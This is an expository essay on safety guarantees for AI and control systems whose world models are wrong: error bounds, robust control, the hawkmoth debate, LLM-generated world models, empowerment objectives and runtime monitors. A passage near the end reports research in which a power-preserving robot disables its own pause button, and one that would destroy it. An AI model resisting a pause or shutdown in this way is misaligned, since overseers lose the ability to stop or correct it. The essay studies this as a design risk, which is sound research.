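For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the most reward available in one step, H is 11 steps. A model 100 times more accurate extends H only to 101 steps. A planner that looks more than H steps ahead may still do well, but the theorem no longer rules out a reversal of size ε.

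### Strong optimization and the closed system

In these experiments the planner had no information beyond its model and found the errors by trial. Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, is about systems powerful enough to reshape the world. It lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually rely on and that such systems would probably break.

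One is *closedness*, the assumption that people can study a phenomenon by itself or in a simplified environment. Shimi argues, using side-channel attacks on computers as the model, that strong optimization would exploit whatever the simplified environment leaves out. A cipher may be mathematically secure, but an attacker can learn the key by measuring how much power the processor uses, which is not part of the mathematics. People who leave such channels out of their model may therefore hide the problem they are worried about.

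Another is the assumption that averages over what could happen now are a good guide to the future. Strong optimization makes improbable states of the world probable, as in the warehouse, where nearly all of the planner's choices came from 2% of the routes.

The argument about closedness needs a qualification. A planner that knows only its model cannot aim at an effect outside that model, but it may produce one by accident or because the effect correlates with a high score. The danger is greater in the gatekeeper design, because the AI that proposes the plans may know things that the verifier's model leaves out. For example, the AI might have learned that people jump aside when the cart's brakes squeal. If the verifier's model covers only position and speed, the verifier will approve a plan that frightens people out of the way by braking noisily.

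Shimi does not try to prove that closedness must fail, or estimate how strong an optimizer has to be before it fails. Shimi allows that designers might enforce the assumption, for example by limiting what the system can affect. For the cart, this could mean a fenced track that people cannot enter. Enforcing the assumption would be much harder for an AI that gives advice, because its advice is useful only if it affects people outside.

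### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Dickson argues that for most of the serious threats from AI, people lack both the science and the data to build a model that could support a guarantee. Biology has no complete set of formal rules. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs to start from the actual state of the world. Researchers at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain in 2024, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem only in a footnote and offer no solution.

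Dickson also writes that supporters mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of zero. In a comment on the post, Martinez Suñe calls this unfair because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Martinez Suñe is correct, but the probability still has to come from a model, so the reply does not answer the objection about missing science and data.

Steve Omohundro replied that the basic science is complete for everyday purposes. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics accounts for everything in ordinary experience, at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, well within that range.

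Omohundro also denied that a proof has to simulate anything. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k keeps the same total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², so its displacement x never exceeds √(2E/k). This one line of algebra holds for all future time, much as the cart's certificate holds for the whole braking distance. The example is a good answer to Dickson's figures about cells and computing, which matter only if the proof needs a full simulation.

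The appeal to known physics is less convincing. Another commenter objected that nobody could predict how water freezes from particle physics alone, and that engineers use separate approximations for each kind of problem, supported by measurements. Even complete laws would not supply the missing data, such as whether the cart is on a wet or dry floor, because they hold on both. The proof about the spring also assumes that nobody pushes the mass.

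Even when physics plays no part, a proof can fail to rule out harm because information is missing. One commenter, who strongly supports proofs about software, gave the example of a program whose series of ordinary requests happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Engineers might well prove that the program does what they intended, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would need a model of every system it might reach, including undiscovered bugs.

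Omohundro's best answer is that engineers can design new systems so that proofs about them are possible, instead of having to verify whatever already exists. Omohundro's priority is infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. They were right, so such designs now take much less work to verify. Good design also reduces the amount of data that a proof needs. A cart on a level floor in a locked, heated hall needs far fewer measurements than the same cart on a pavement, because its builders have removed most of what could go wrong. Engineers cannot redesign the human body in the same way, so Dickson's objection remains strong for a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless.

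## Putting a number on the model's error

Builders can still use a world model they know is wrong if they can show an upper limit on its error. They then add the possible effect of that error to the risk the verifier calculated. The main difficulty is finding a limit that holds wherever the plan takes the system.

### How errors add up over a plan

Suppose a verifier has shown that, in the model, a plan has a chance p of violating the specification within n steps. The real chance depends on how far the model's predictions can be from the truth at each step. A common measure of this error is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model puts the chance of a skid in the next step at 1% and the real chance is 3%, the distance is at least 0.02.

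Let δ be the largest distance at any step. Imagine the model and the world running side by side, with their random outcomes matched as closely as the probabilities allow. At each step they part with a probability of at most δ, so they stay together for all n steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^n. While they stay together, the world violates the specification only if the model does. Therefore

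real chance of a violation ≤ p + 1 − (1 − δ)^n.

| Error per step, δ | Risk added over 1,000 steps | Risk added over 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.63 | Almost 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| 0.000000003 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. δ has to be below about 3 in a billion to keep the added risk for one hour to one in 10,000, the figure in Dalrymple's sample specification.

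Dalrymple and colleagues give the p = 0 case of this bound in a footnote. If a plan is proven safe in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The bound is exact if every error leads straight to an accident. Most errors are harmless, so it is usually far too pessimistic, but nobody can improve on it without knowing which errors are harmless.

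The limit δ has to hold in every situation that the chosen policy can reach, so a low average error is not enough. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that learned its world model mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot then finds that a rarely used shortcut scores better. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain none of the forklifts that drive there.

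Suppose, for example, that one in 1,000 recorded steps was in the shortcut, and that the model's error is 0.5 there and zero elsewhere. The average error is then 0.0005, which would add only about one percentage point to the risk of a 20-step trip. But a robot that spends all 20 steps in the shortcut has no useful guarantee, because the added risk could be as high as 1 − 0.5^20, which is almost 1. The optimizer's curse makes the robot more likely to choose such a route than it would be by chance.

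Total variation distance also ignores how close a wrong prediction is. If a model predicts a speed of exactly 9.5 m/s and the cart's real speed is 9.51 m/s, the predicted and real distributions have no outcome in common, so δ is 1 and the bound is useless. Builders can avoid this by having the model predict a range and counting an error only when the real outcome falls outside it. If the verifier has checked every outcome in the range, the same formula applies, with δ as the probability that the real outcome falls outside the range.

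### Discounted rewards and distances between states

Many planners maximize a discounted total, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, for some number γ below 1. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much the value of a policy can differ between the model and the world. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right, the difference is at most

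γδ/(1 − γ)².

The total discounted reward from any state lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so an error of δ in the probabilities of the next state can change the expected value by at most δ/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, and the discounted sum of these changes is at most γδ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the policy's value may be wrong by up to 9.9 out of a possible 100. With γ = 0.999, it may be wrong by up to 999 out of a possible 1,000, so the lemma provides almost no guarantee for planners that look far ahead. To use the lemma, engineers need the range of the rewards and the largest error in the transition probabilities at any state the policy can reach. If the model's rewards may also be wrong, the bound grows by the largest reward error divided by 1 − γ.

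Discounting is poorly suited to safety. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash after 1,000 steps counts only 0.00004 times as much as a crash now. A model could miss nearly all late crashes and still give an accurate discounted total.

The lemma also assumes that the model and the world have the same states, whereas a simplified model merges many real states into one. Computer scientists call two states *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are again bisimilar. Merging such states loses nothing that matters for reward. But exact bisimilarity is fragile, because it fails if the chance of a skid is 1% in one state and 1.001% in the other. Researchers therefore use a distance between states,

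d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γW(a) ],

where r is the reward and W(a) is the average distance between the next states after action a, once they have been paired as closely as the probabilities allow. The definition refers to itself, but repeated calculation settles on one answer because γ is below 1. The best achievable values of two states differ by at most d. Calculating d requires the rewards and transition probabilities of both states, and when one of them is a state of the real world, somebody has to estimate these from data.

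Control engineers use a related idea, *approximate bisimulation*, that suits safety better. They show that the model can match every move of the real system while staying within some distance ε of it. If ε is 20 cm, the verifier only has to show that the cart in the model stays more than 20 cm from the wall.

This requires a limit on the new error at each step and a proof that old errors shrink. Suppose each step adds up to 5 cm of error to the cart's position. If the controller steers the cart back towards its planned path and halves any existing error at each step, the total never exceeds 10 cm, however long the run. If existing errors instead grow by 10% a step, the total can reach 58 m after 50 steps, even though the model is just as accurate over a single step.

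### What a run of clean tests can establish

To estimate δ, engineers can fix a range of braking decelerations in advance and then test the brakes N times. If the chance of a result outside the range is δ, the probability that all N results fall inside it is (1 − δ)^N. This probability falls to 5% when δ is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if every result falls inside the range, the engineers can be 95% confident that δ is below about 3/N. For 99.9% confidence, the limit is 6.9/N. If one result falls outside the range, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/N. If the engineers then widen the range to include that result, they have to start the count again.

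Tiny error rates take a very long time to establish this way. Showing that the rate is below 3 in a billion per step takes about a billion steps without a surprise, or roughly 30,000 hours at ten steps a second. But 30,000 hours without a crash would show directly that the chance of a crash is below one in 10,000 per hour. For a single plan, measuring the model's error therefore saves no testing, and it is a stricter test because the record must be free of every surprise, not only crashes. The measurements save testing when they cover many plans, as the cart's braking range does.

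A model that describes how parts combine can also reduce the number of tests needed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to work out how failures of parts cause a failure of the whole. If two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n uses, both fail together at most once in n² uses. For example, if each of two brakes passes about 3,000 tests without a failure, the results support a limit of one failure in 1,000 for each brake, and so one in a million for both together. Testing the pair directly would take about 3 million trials. This reduction depends entirely on the brakes failing independently, which they would not do on a wet floor because it weakens both at once.

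The tests also have to be independent. Suppose engineers make 50 stops a day on 20 days, and the floor is either wet or dry for a whole day. The 1,000 stops then provide only 20 independent trials of the floor's condition. The 95% limit on the share of days with an unexpected floor is about 14%, whereas calculating with N = 1,000 would give 0.3%.

### Learned models with measured errors

Machine-learning researchers are trying to compute such figures for models that a system learns for itself. Delgrange points to recent methods that learn a simplified model together with an estimate of its *abstraction error*, the error that comes from merging states. The estimates are cautious, and they often assume that the data come from a fixed source or that the system has explored every state, neither of which holds once the policy changes.

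Delgrange proposes updating the estimates during use and keeping a separate one for each region. The verifier would then treat the forklift shortcut as uncertified until the robot had collected data there. A planner could also look fewer steps ahead wherever the model is less reliable. A related method, a form of robust planning, accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one in every model consistent with the data. Existing versions of this method need a lot of data and don't scale to large problems. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda, so it reports no tests of the combined system.

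A learned model can do much better when people can write down the rules of a domain exactly. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators as ordinary programs and compared them with three hand-written simulators, including one of patients queueing for treatment. The generated programs matched the hand-written ones exactly in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one mistake in every run. The paper gives the familiar explanation that predictions with an error rate of ε per step have a probability of only about (1 − ε)^t of staying exact for t steps.

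Even this perfect record over 24 trials is weak evidence of reliability. The 95% interval for the share of exact runs is 86% to 100%, so up to about one run in seven could still go wrong. This bound is slightly higher than the one from the 3/N rule because the interval is two-sided.

The "reality" in these tests was also a short program. Before accepting a generated program, the system checks that it runs and that it follows declared rules on a set of test cases. When a weak language model wrote the programs, the check accepted all of them, although none was correct in every branch. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that a program that passes may still differ from the real dynamics. An exact program removes the errors that accumulate from step to step, but if its declared rules are wrong, it repeats the same mistake every time.

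### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Control engineers have relied on simplified models for much longer than AI developers, and they learned that a controller proven to perform well in a model may fail if the model is even slightly wrong. The best-known example is the linear–quadratic–Gaussian (LQG) controller. It is the best possible controller for a model with linear equations and noise that follows a bell curve, when the goal is to minimize a sum of squared errors and squared control effort. One part of it estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and another multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers, called gains, to get the control signal.

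When a controller of this type can measure the whole state directly, the system stays stable as long as the real actuator (the motor or brake that carries out commands) has more than half the strength it has in the model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that there is no safety margin that holds for all controllers that must estimate the state.

Doyle proved this with an example that has only two state variables. Let m be the strength of the real actuator divided by its strength in the model. The system can be stable only if

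m < 1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

where q is the weight that the designers give to errors relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances in the model. If q and σ are both 1, the system becomes unstable when the actuator is 5.6% stronger than in the model. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. The controller is optimal in the model in both cases. Engineers had often chosen large values like these as an informal way of making a design less sensitive to errors, and in this example they did the opposite.

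Doyle's result shows that an LQG controller can be fragile even though it is optimal in the model, so designers have to check the margin of each one. As a remedy, Doyle suggested designing the estimator for noise that doesn't exist. The controller would then no longer be optimal for the most accurate model, but it might tolerate larger errors. Adding another false assumption to the model may therefore make the real system safer, as in Holtman's planning worlds, though for a different reason.

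### Stability proofs that left out fast dynamics

Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains while running, so engineers can use them on systems whose properties they don't know exactly. In the late 1970s, theorists proved that several such controllers keep a system stable from any starting point. The proofs assumed that designers know the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of accumulation between the control signal and the output. This assumption is almost always false because every real machine has additional fast responses, such as the flexing of a shaft.

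Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what follows. In the designers' model, the output y responds to the control signal u according to dy/dt = −y + 2u. The simulated real system was, in engineers' notation,

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The factor 2/(s + 1) is the model. The other factor is a response that dies away about 15 times as quickly, with almost no oscillation. It hardly affects slow signals. The controller would have kept this system stable if its gains had been fixed at their starting values.

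| Command | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle while a gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles for a long time with an error, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the real system responds half a cycle late, so each correction arrives when it makes the error worse. In the other cases, the gains drift because a disturbance that the controller cannot remove puts the same sine wave in both the output error and a measured signal. The controller changes each gain at a rate proportional to the product of these two, which then contains sin²(ωt). That term averages one half instead of zero, so the gain keeps changing in the same direction.

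This drift would never cause instability in the model. If the controller subtracts k times the output from its command, the modeled system is stable for every positive k, but the real system becomes unstable when k exceeds about 17. The gain k started at 0.65, so it had to drift a long way before anything went wrong. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. If that disturbance is a tenth as large, the drift takes 100 times as long, so an engineer could easily finish testing before seeing any sign of trouble.

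This is the forklift problem in another form. The model would have looked accurate in a test with slow signals, but the controller's own adjustments moved the gains to values at which the fast response mattered.

Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, argued in a commentary printed with the paper that the command signal caused the difficulty. A constant command provides enough information to determine one gain, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift together without visibly affecting the output. Commands that vary enough, at low enough frequencies, prevent this. Where engineers cannot choose the commands, they can switch adaptation off when the data carry too little information, which Åström summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that varied commands help, but warned that the modelling error such a system can tolerate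 may still be extremely small.

Later assessments of these controllers were less negative. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in a report with the same title, concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version allows their use where a known stable backup controller or another safety net can take over. According to a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers then developed modifications to counteract the instabilities, but guaranteed robustness margins for adaptive control came much later. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, still describe robustness to omitted dynamics as a long-standing problem. They solve it for linear systems whose states the controller can measure, by keeping the adaptive gains within a boundary.

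### The small-gain condition

Robust control, the branch of engineering that grew out of such failures, includes a limit on the model's error in the proof. Its basic tool is the *small-gain condition*. A component's gain is the largest possible ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. (This is a more general use of the word than for a controller's fixed multipliers.) When two stable components are connected in a loop, each trip around the loop multiplies a signal's size by at most the product of their gains. If the product is 0.5, a signal of size 1 returns as at most 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. The loop is therefore stable whenever the product is below 1.

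To apply this to a false model, engineers treat the model's error as one of the two components and the rest of the loop as the other. For a linear system they can check each frequency separately. The condition is

|E(ω)| × |T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency ω,

where E is the model's relative error and T measures how strongly the loop in the model responds at that frequency. The proof needs an upper limit on the size of the error at each frequency, but it doesn't need to know the cause of the error or its timing.

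For the system that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, with a fixed feedback strength k, the figures are as follows.

| Frequency, radians per second | Relative error of the model | Product when k = 0.65 | Product when k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 85% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 16.1 | 113% | 0.09 | 1.03 |

The model is more than 100% wrong at high frequencies, yet the controller with k = 0.65 is safe by a wide margin because it hardly responds at those frequencies. With k = 20 the condition fails, and the real system is unstable. If engineers know the size of the error at every frequency, they can use the condition to certify values of k up to about 17, which is almost exactly the true limit. If they know only that the error never exceeds 120%, they can certify values only up to 2.5. Knowing the error more precisely therefore allows better performance, much as a narrower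 braking range lets the cart drive faster.

The condition cannot certify the adaptive controllers, because Rohrs and colleagues proved that the controllers' adjustment mechanism has infinite gain. The product of that gain and the model's error is infinite unless the error is exactly zero. The condition also covers only stability, so engineers need a further calculation to show that a stable cart will not hit the wall.

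### Small errors in the equations

Philosophers of science have debated whether a small error in a model's equations can make its forecasts useless. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that it can, with an imaginary pond of fish. A forecaster believes that the density r of the fish, as a share of the maximum, changes from one week to the next by the rule

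r → 4r(1 − r).

The true rule mixes 90% of this formula with 10% of a slightly different one, (16/5)(r − 2r³ + r⁴). For any starting density, the true rule and the first formula give results that differ by at most 0.005 after one week.

The forecaster doesn't know the starting density exactly, so they run the model from 1,024 possible starting points to get a probability for each range of densities. After two and four weeks, these probabilities are close to those from the true rule. After eight weeks, the two forecasts hardly overlap, so the model gives a high probability to densities that don't occur and a very low one to those that do. Frigg and colleagues repeated this with 2,048 starting distributions. Only about a quarter of the eight-week forecasts agreed with the true rule, and almost half were as misleading as the first.

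Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, were not safe to bet on. In another simulation, the forecaster opened a casino with £1 million and set odds using the four-week probabilities. Nine gamblers, who had no more information than the casino, each bet a tenth of their money on events within a fixed band of probability. Most of the 2,048 simulated casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40.

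The failure occurs because, under the forecaster's rule, a small error doubles each week on average. An error of 0.005 in the first week becomes about 0.04 by the fourth and 0.64 by the eighth, which is large because r can lie only between 0 and 1. The example shows that a model with a small error at each step can still have a large error later, which is consistent with all the bounds above.

Frigg and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first have to show that it is structurally stable. In a structurally stable system, a small change in the equations changes the possible paths only a little. Frigg and colleagues cite mathematical results on this property, which many systems lack, but describe the mathematical part of their argument as plausible rather than proven. They call the damage done by small structural errors the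 "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting state grow. Forecasters can deal with the butterfly effect by running the model from many possible starting states, but this doesn't help if the equations are wrong.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that structural stability is the wrong test. It concerns the overall pattern of a system's paths, and its modern definition contains no measure of error. A model also fails the test if just one of the infinitely many models near it has a different pattern. They point out that the solar system is structurally unstable, but astronomers predict it very well. The usual definition covers only rules that can be run backwards, which excludes the rule for the fish because densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

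They also object to calling the two fish rules close. One can add any bounded formula to a rule and make the difference after one step as small as one likes by reducing the formula's weight. Two models that are close in this sense may therefore soon diverge or stay close forever. To support a general warning, Frigg and colleagues would have to show that real modelling errors resemble the one they chose. According to Nabergall and colleagues, climate modellers find that most small changes to their models do not have large effects.

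But they concede that some small differences between models do lead to very different predictions. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the European weather model predicted its landfall very accurately, while the American model, which differed only slightly, predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They conclude that people have to examine the evidence for each model and each use. The dispute is not settled, since Frigg and Smith (2022) argue in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail.

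Nabergall and colleagues have the better case about forecasting, since the fish example alone does not show how common such failures are. For safety proofs, however, Frigg and colleagues are right about the burden of proof. A forecaster can reasonably ignore a strange nearby model that is very unlikely to be true, but a verifier who offers a guarantee for every model within a certain distance has to include that one unless there is evidence against it. Both sides agree that accuracy over one step is not enough, so the verifier also needs to know how fast errors grow.

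Fast growth in the model's error does less harm when the system can measure its situation often and adjust its plan. For example, a fish farmer who counts the stock every two weeks never has to rely on an eight-week forecast.

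## Checking the model before and during use

Checks during use, like the fish farmer's counts, can protect a plan that a verifier has approved. People can also catch errors earlier by examining the model before anyone plans with it. This work matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann writes in her programme thesis for ARIA that when AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If AI systems write the world models too, somebody has to check whether those models describe the right situation.

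### World models written by language models

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well five language models turn a plain-English description into a formal world model. Its benchmark has 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments that test the scoring method, 9 simple games, 11 open-ended situations and 14 situations in which the right action depends on local norms. The paper analyses 410 world models that the language models wrote for the last three groups. Each world model had to list the players, the states, each player's available actions, the probabilities of the next state and what each player observes.

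The first test was a mechanical audit, which checks, for example, that the program runs, that probabilities add up to 1 and that no action leads to a nonexistent state. In the games, 134 of 135 world models passed. Because the rules of these games are known, the researchers also wrote a reference model for each, and only 28 of the generated models matched it exactly. They scored similarity from 0 (no shared structure) to 1 (an exact match), ignoring differences in naming. The score combines the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces with the share of the generated model that the reference supports. The mean was 0.366 and the median 0.178.

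Of the 107 models that did not match, 99 had the wrong number of states in which the game ends, 55 had extra states and 52 had extra transitions. For one game whose reference model has two bid levels, Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four bid levels and 101 states, although the case ruled out invented amounts. All 27 of its game models passed the audit, yet its mean agreement was the lowest of the five language models, at 0.171. Llama 3.3, a much older system, produced the most exact matches, nine out of 27. Results also varied between identical requests. Only four of the 45 combinations of language model and game gave an exact match all three times.

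In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out rather than adding them. Two language models can also pass the same audit but build very different world models. At least one player had a choice between actions in all 11 valid world models from Claude Opus 5, but in only one of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten of Claude's included chance events, compared with one of GPT's.

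The kind of error in a model matters a great deal for a safety proof. Including accidents that can't happen makes the verifier's check stricter, as in a sound over-approximation, but omitting ones that can happen makes it unsound. Including options that aren't available can be just as dangerous as omitting accidents, because the verifier may approve a plan that relies on a nonexistent escape route. The agreement score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

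The score has other limits, which the paper acknowledges. A situation may have several reasonable models, and the score penalises one for being more detailed than the reference. In the toy environments, a hand-written model that missed almost nothing scored 0.68 because it branched more finely. The comparison also goes only three steps from the start. Nobody ran a planner on the generated models, so the results don't show how often a difference would have led to a worse plan. A mean of 0.366 therefore doesn't mean that almost two-thirds of the average model is wrong. The invented bids are clearly an error, though, and the audit missed them.

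In the scenarios about local norms, the researchers compared prompts that named the country with prompts that did not. Naming it lowered structural agreement for three of the four language models tested both ways, most of all for Qwen 3.8, from 0.686 to 0.543. For a fifth model, the researchers estimated one of the two figures from the results of the others. The results of automated checks of meaning hardly changed. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. Llama 3.3 wrote a model of eight states for India, in which two steps lead from analysing the evidence to acting on the complaint, and a chain of 16 states for the label "USA (Native American)".

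Djaffal and colleagues do not call this bias, because no human annotators have yet judged whether the differences are justified. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since each condition had only one sample and Qwen, whose models changed most with the country, also varied most between identical requests in the games.

### Human power computed from a model

Such errors matter most when the safety measure is computed from the world model. For example, to decide whether an action is reversible, a program searches the model for a path back to the earlier state. If the model contains a path back that doesn't exist in reality, the program will treat an irreversible action as harmless.

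A more ambitious measure comes from Jobst Heitzig, who also worked on the benchmark, and Ram Potham. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system should try to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The system doesn't need to know which goals people actually have. It starts from C, the probability that a person would reach a given goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. It then adds up the squares of C over all possible goals and takes the logarithm:

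I = log₂ Σ C².

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, and so has a 50% chance of each of four outcomes, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring therefore rewards reliability. In its simplest setting, the formula for several people is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I),

where the sum runs over the people. The person with the least power contributes most to the sum, so the system gains little by giving more options to people who already have many. A further formula extends P over time and uncertainty.

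Suppose a robot in a care home could block a corridor, leaving one resident able to reach one room instead of two, and another able to reach four instead of two. The sum includes 1/n for each person, where n is the number of rooms that person can reach for certain. Now suppose the world model wrongly treats two more rooms as reachable for the first resident, when they are actually behind a locked door.

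| World model | P if the corridor stays open | P if the robot blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the first resident can reach two rooms, or one after the blocking | 0 | −0.32 |
| Mistaken: the first resident can reach four rooms, or three after the blocking | 0.42 | 0.78 |

With the correct model, the robot should not block the corridor, because doing so would take away the first resident's last choice. Blocking it looks like an improvement if the robot uses the mistaken model.

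Partly because models contain errors, Heitzig and Potham want the robot to choose its actions at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(βQ), rather than always take the action with the highest score. Here Q is the score of an action and β sets how strongly the robot favours high scores. With β = 5 and the scores in the table, the robot blocks the corridor 78% of the time with the mistaken model and 25% of the time with the correct one. Randomness reduces the effect of the error, but it also leads to some bad choices even when the model is right.

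The idea has worked in a very small simulated world that the robot could explore directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports an experiment in which a person in a grid stood behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go.

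Both papers warn that faults in training could lead to a kind of wishful thinking, with world models that are "convenient" but inaccurate, especially about human behaviour. This is a danger because a model that overrates what people can do also gives the robot a better score. The 2026 paper adds that the same thing could happen with the model's level of detail and its list of possible goals.

Two of their results show how sensitive the robot's behaviour is to errors in the model. In the first, the best number of options for the robot to offer a person is about e^b − 1, where b measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves their goal. If b is actually 2, the robot should offer about six options, but if the model puts b at 3, it offers 19, which is far too many for that person. In the second, the robot usually lets people pause it, but not if it expects them to lose too much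 power without its help. A model that overestimates the robot's usefulness could therefore lead it to disable its own pause button. Even with a correct model, the robot disables a button that would destroy it for most settings of the model's parameters.

### What a human auditor can see

A formal model states its assumptions explicitly, so an auditor can read and check them. Anyone who compares the bidding model with the rules of the game can find the two extra bids, and anyone who reads the cart's model can see that it assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² and ask for the brake tests. Reading the model does not show whether that figure is correct, and it is a poor way to find omissions, because a model that leaves out a pedestrian has no line about one to question. Both problems get worse as models get longer. A person can read every transition in a model with eight states, but will probably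 skim one with 101.

Automated checklists cannot yet replace other checks. The checklists that Djaffal and colleagues used to look for required and forbidden elements passed all 135 game models, including the one that had failed the mechanical audit. Ammann's thesis therefore calls for tools that help people audit by presenting edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. An auditor who overlooks a missing rule in the text might well notice it when the tool displays a run in which the cart drives through a closed door. Ammann also argues against letting AI write world models entirely on its own, because its mistakes or deliberate manipulation could then enter the one part that the proof assumes is correct.

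Auditors also need to know which details are worth checking. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, suggest testing this by adding a credible future to the model, or removing one, and seeing whether that changes which actions are acceptable or which one is best. In their main example, a car is waiting to turn left across traffic with its view blocked. The road is most likely clear, but including the much less likely future in which a pedestrian steps out from behind the obstacle can make it wrong to accelerate. The test only covers futures that someone has already thought of.

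Whether a readable model is less accurate depends on what it has to be accurate about. A learned model with millions of parameters usually predicts the next camera image better than a page of equations does. But Ma and colleagues point out that two futures can look almost the same on camera, even though in one of them a guardrail and a neighbouring car leave no room to swerve. A short model that includes the room to swerve would be more accurate about what matters. For machines whose safety depends on a few measurable quantities, such as the cart's weakest braking, making the model readable therefore mostly reduces its precision. Readability and accuracy do conflict where nobody knows which few quantities matter, as with human behaviour.

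An audit also covers only the version of the model that people read. Wang and colleagues note that errors in a world model can persist through updates, and that the feedback the model learns from can introduce new ones. A model that keeps learning during use needs either a new audit after each change or continuous checking.

### Deriving a monitor from the proof

A *runtime monitor* compares observations with the model's predictions during use and triggers a fallback when they disagree. Choosing what to compare is difficult. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the comparison from the verified model by formal proof, so if the check passes, the safety proof covers what the machine has just done.

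Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow f, which is negative when water drains out. The model states that the level then changes at exactly the rate f. This is an idealization, because it ignores disturbances in the pipes and the influence of the water level on the flow. If m is the maximum level, the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

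−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The next decision comes within ε seconds, so the level can rise by at most m − x before then, and the tank in the model never overflows.

The monitor takes two successive measurements, x and x⁺, and the time t between them, and checks whether the model allows the step from one to the other. For the tank, this amounts to checking that the flow was in the permitted range, that t was at most ε, and that

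x⁺ = x + ft, with x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the controller acts every second and the level is 99.5 litres. The controller may let in at most 0.5 litres per second, and it chooses to let in 0.4. If the sensor reads 99.9 litres one second later, the step fits the model. If it reads 99.95, then 0.45 litres came in, which is more than the model allows for that choice. The tank has not overflowed, but the proof no longer applies, so the fallback takes over.

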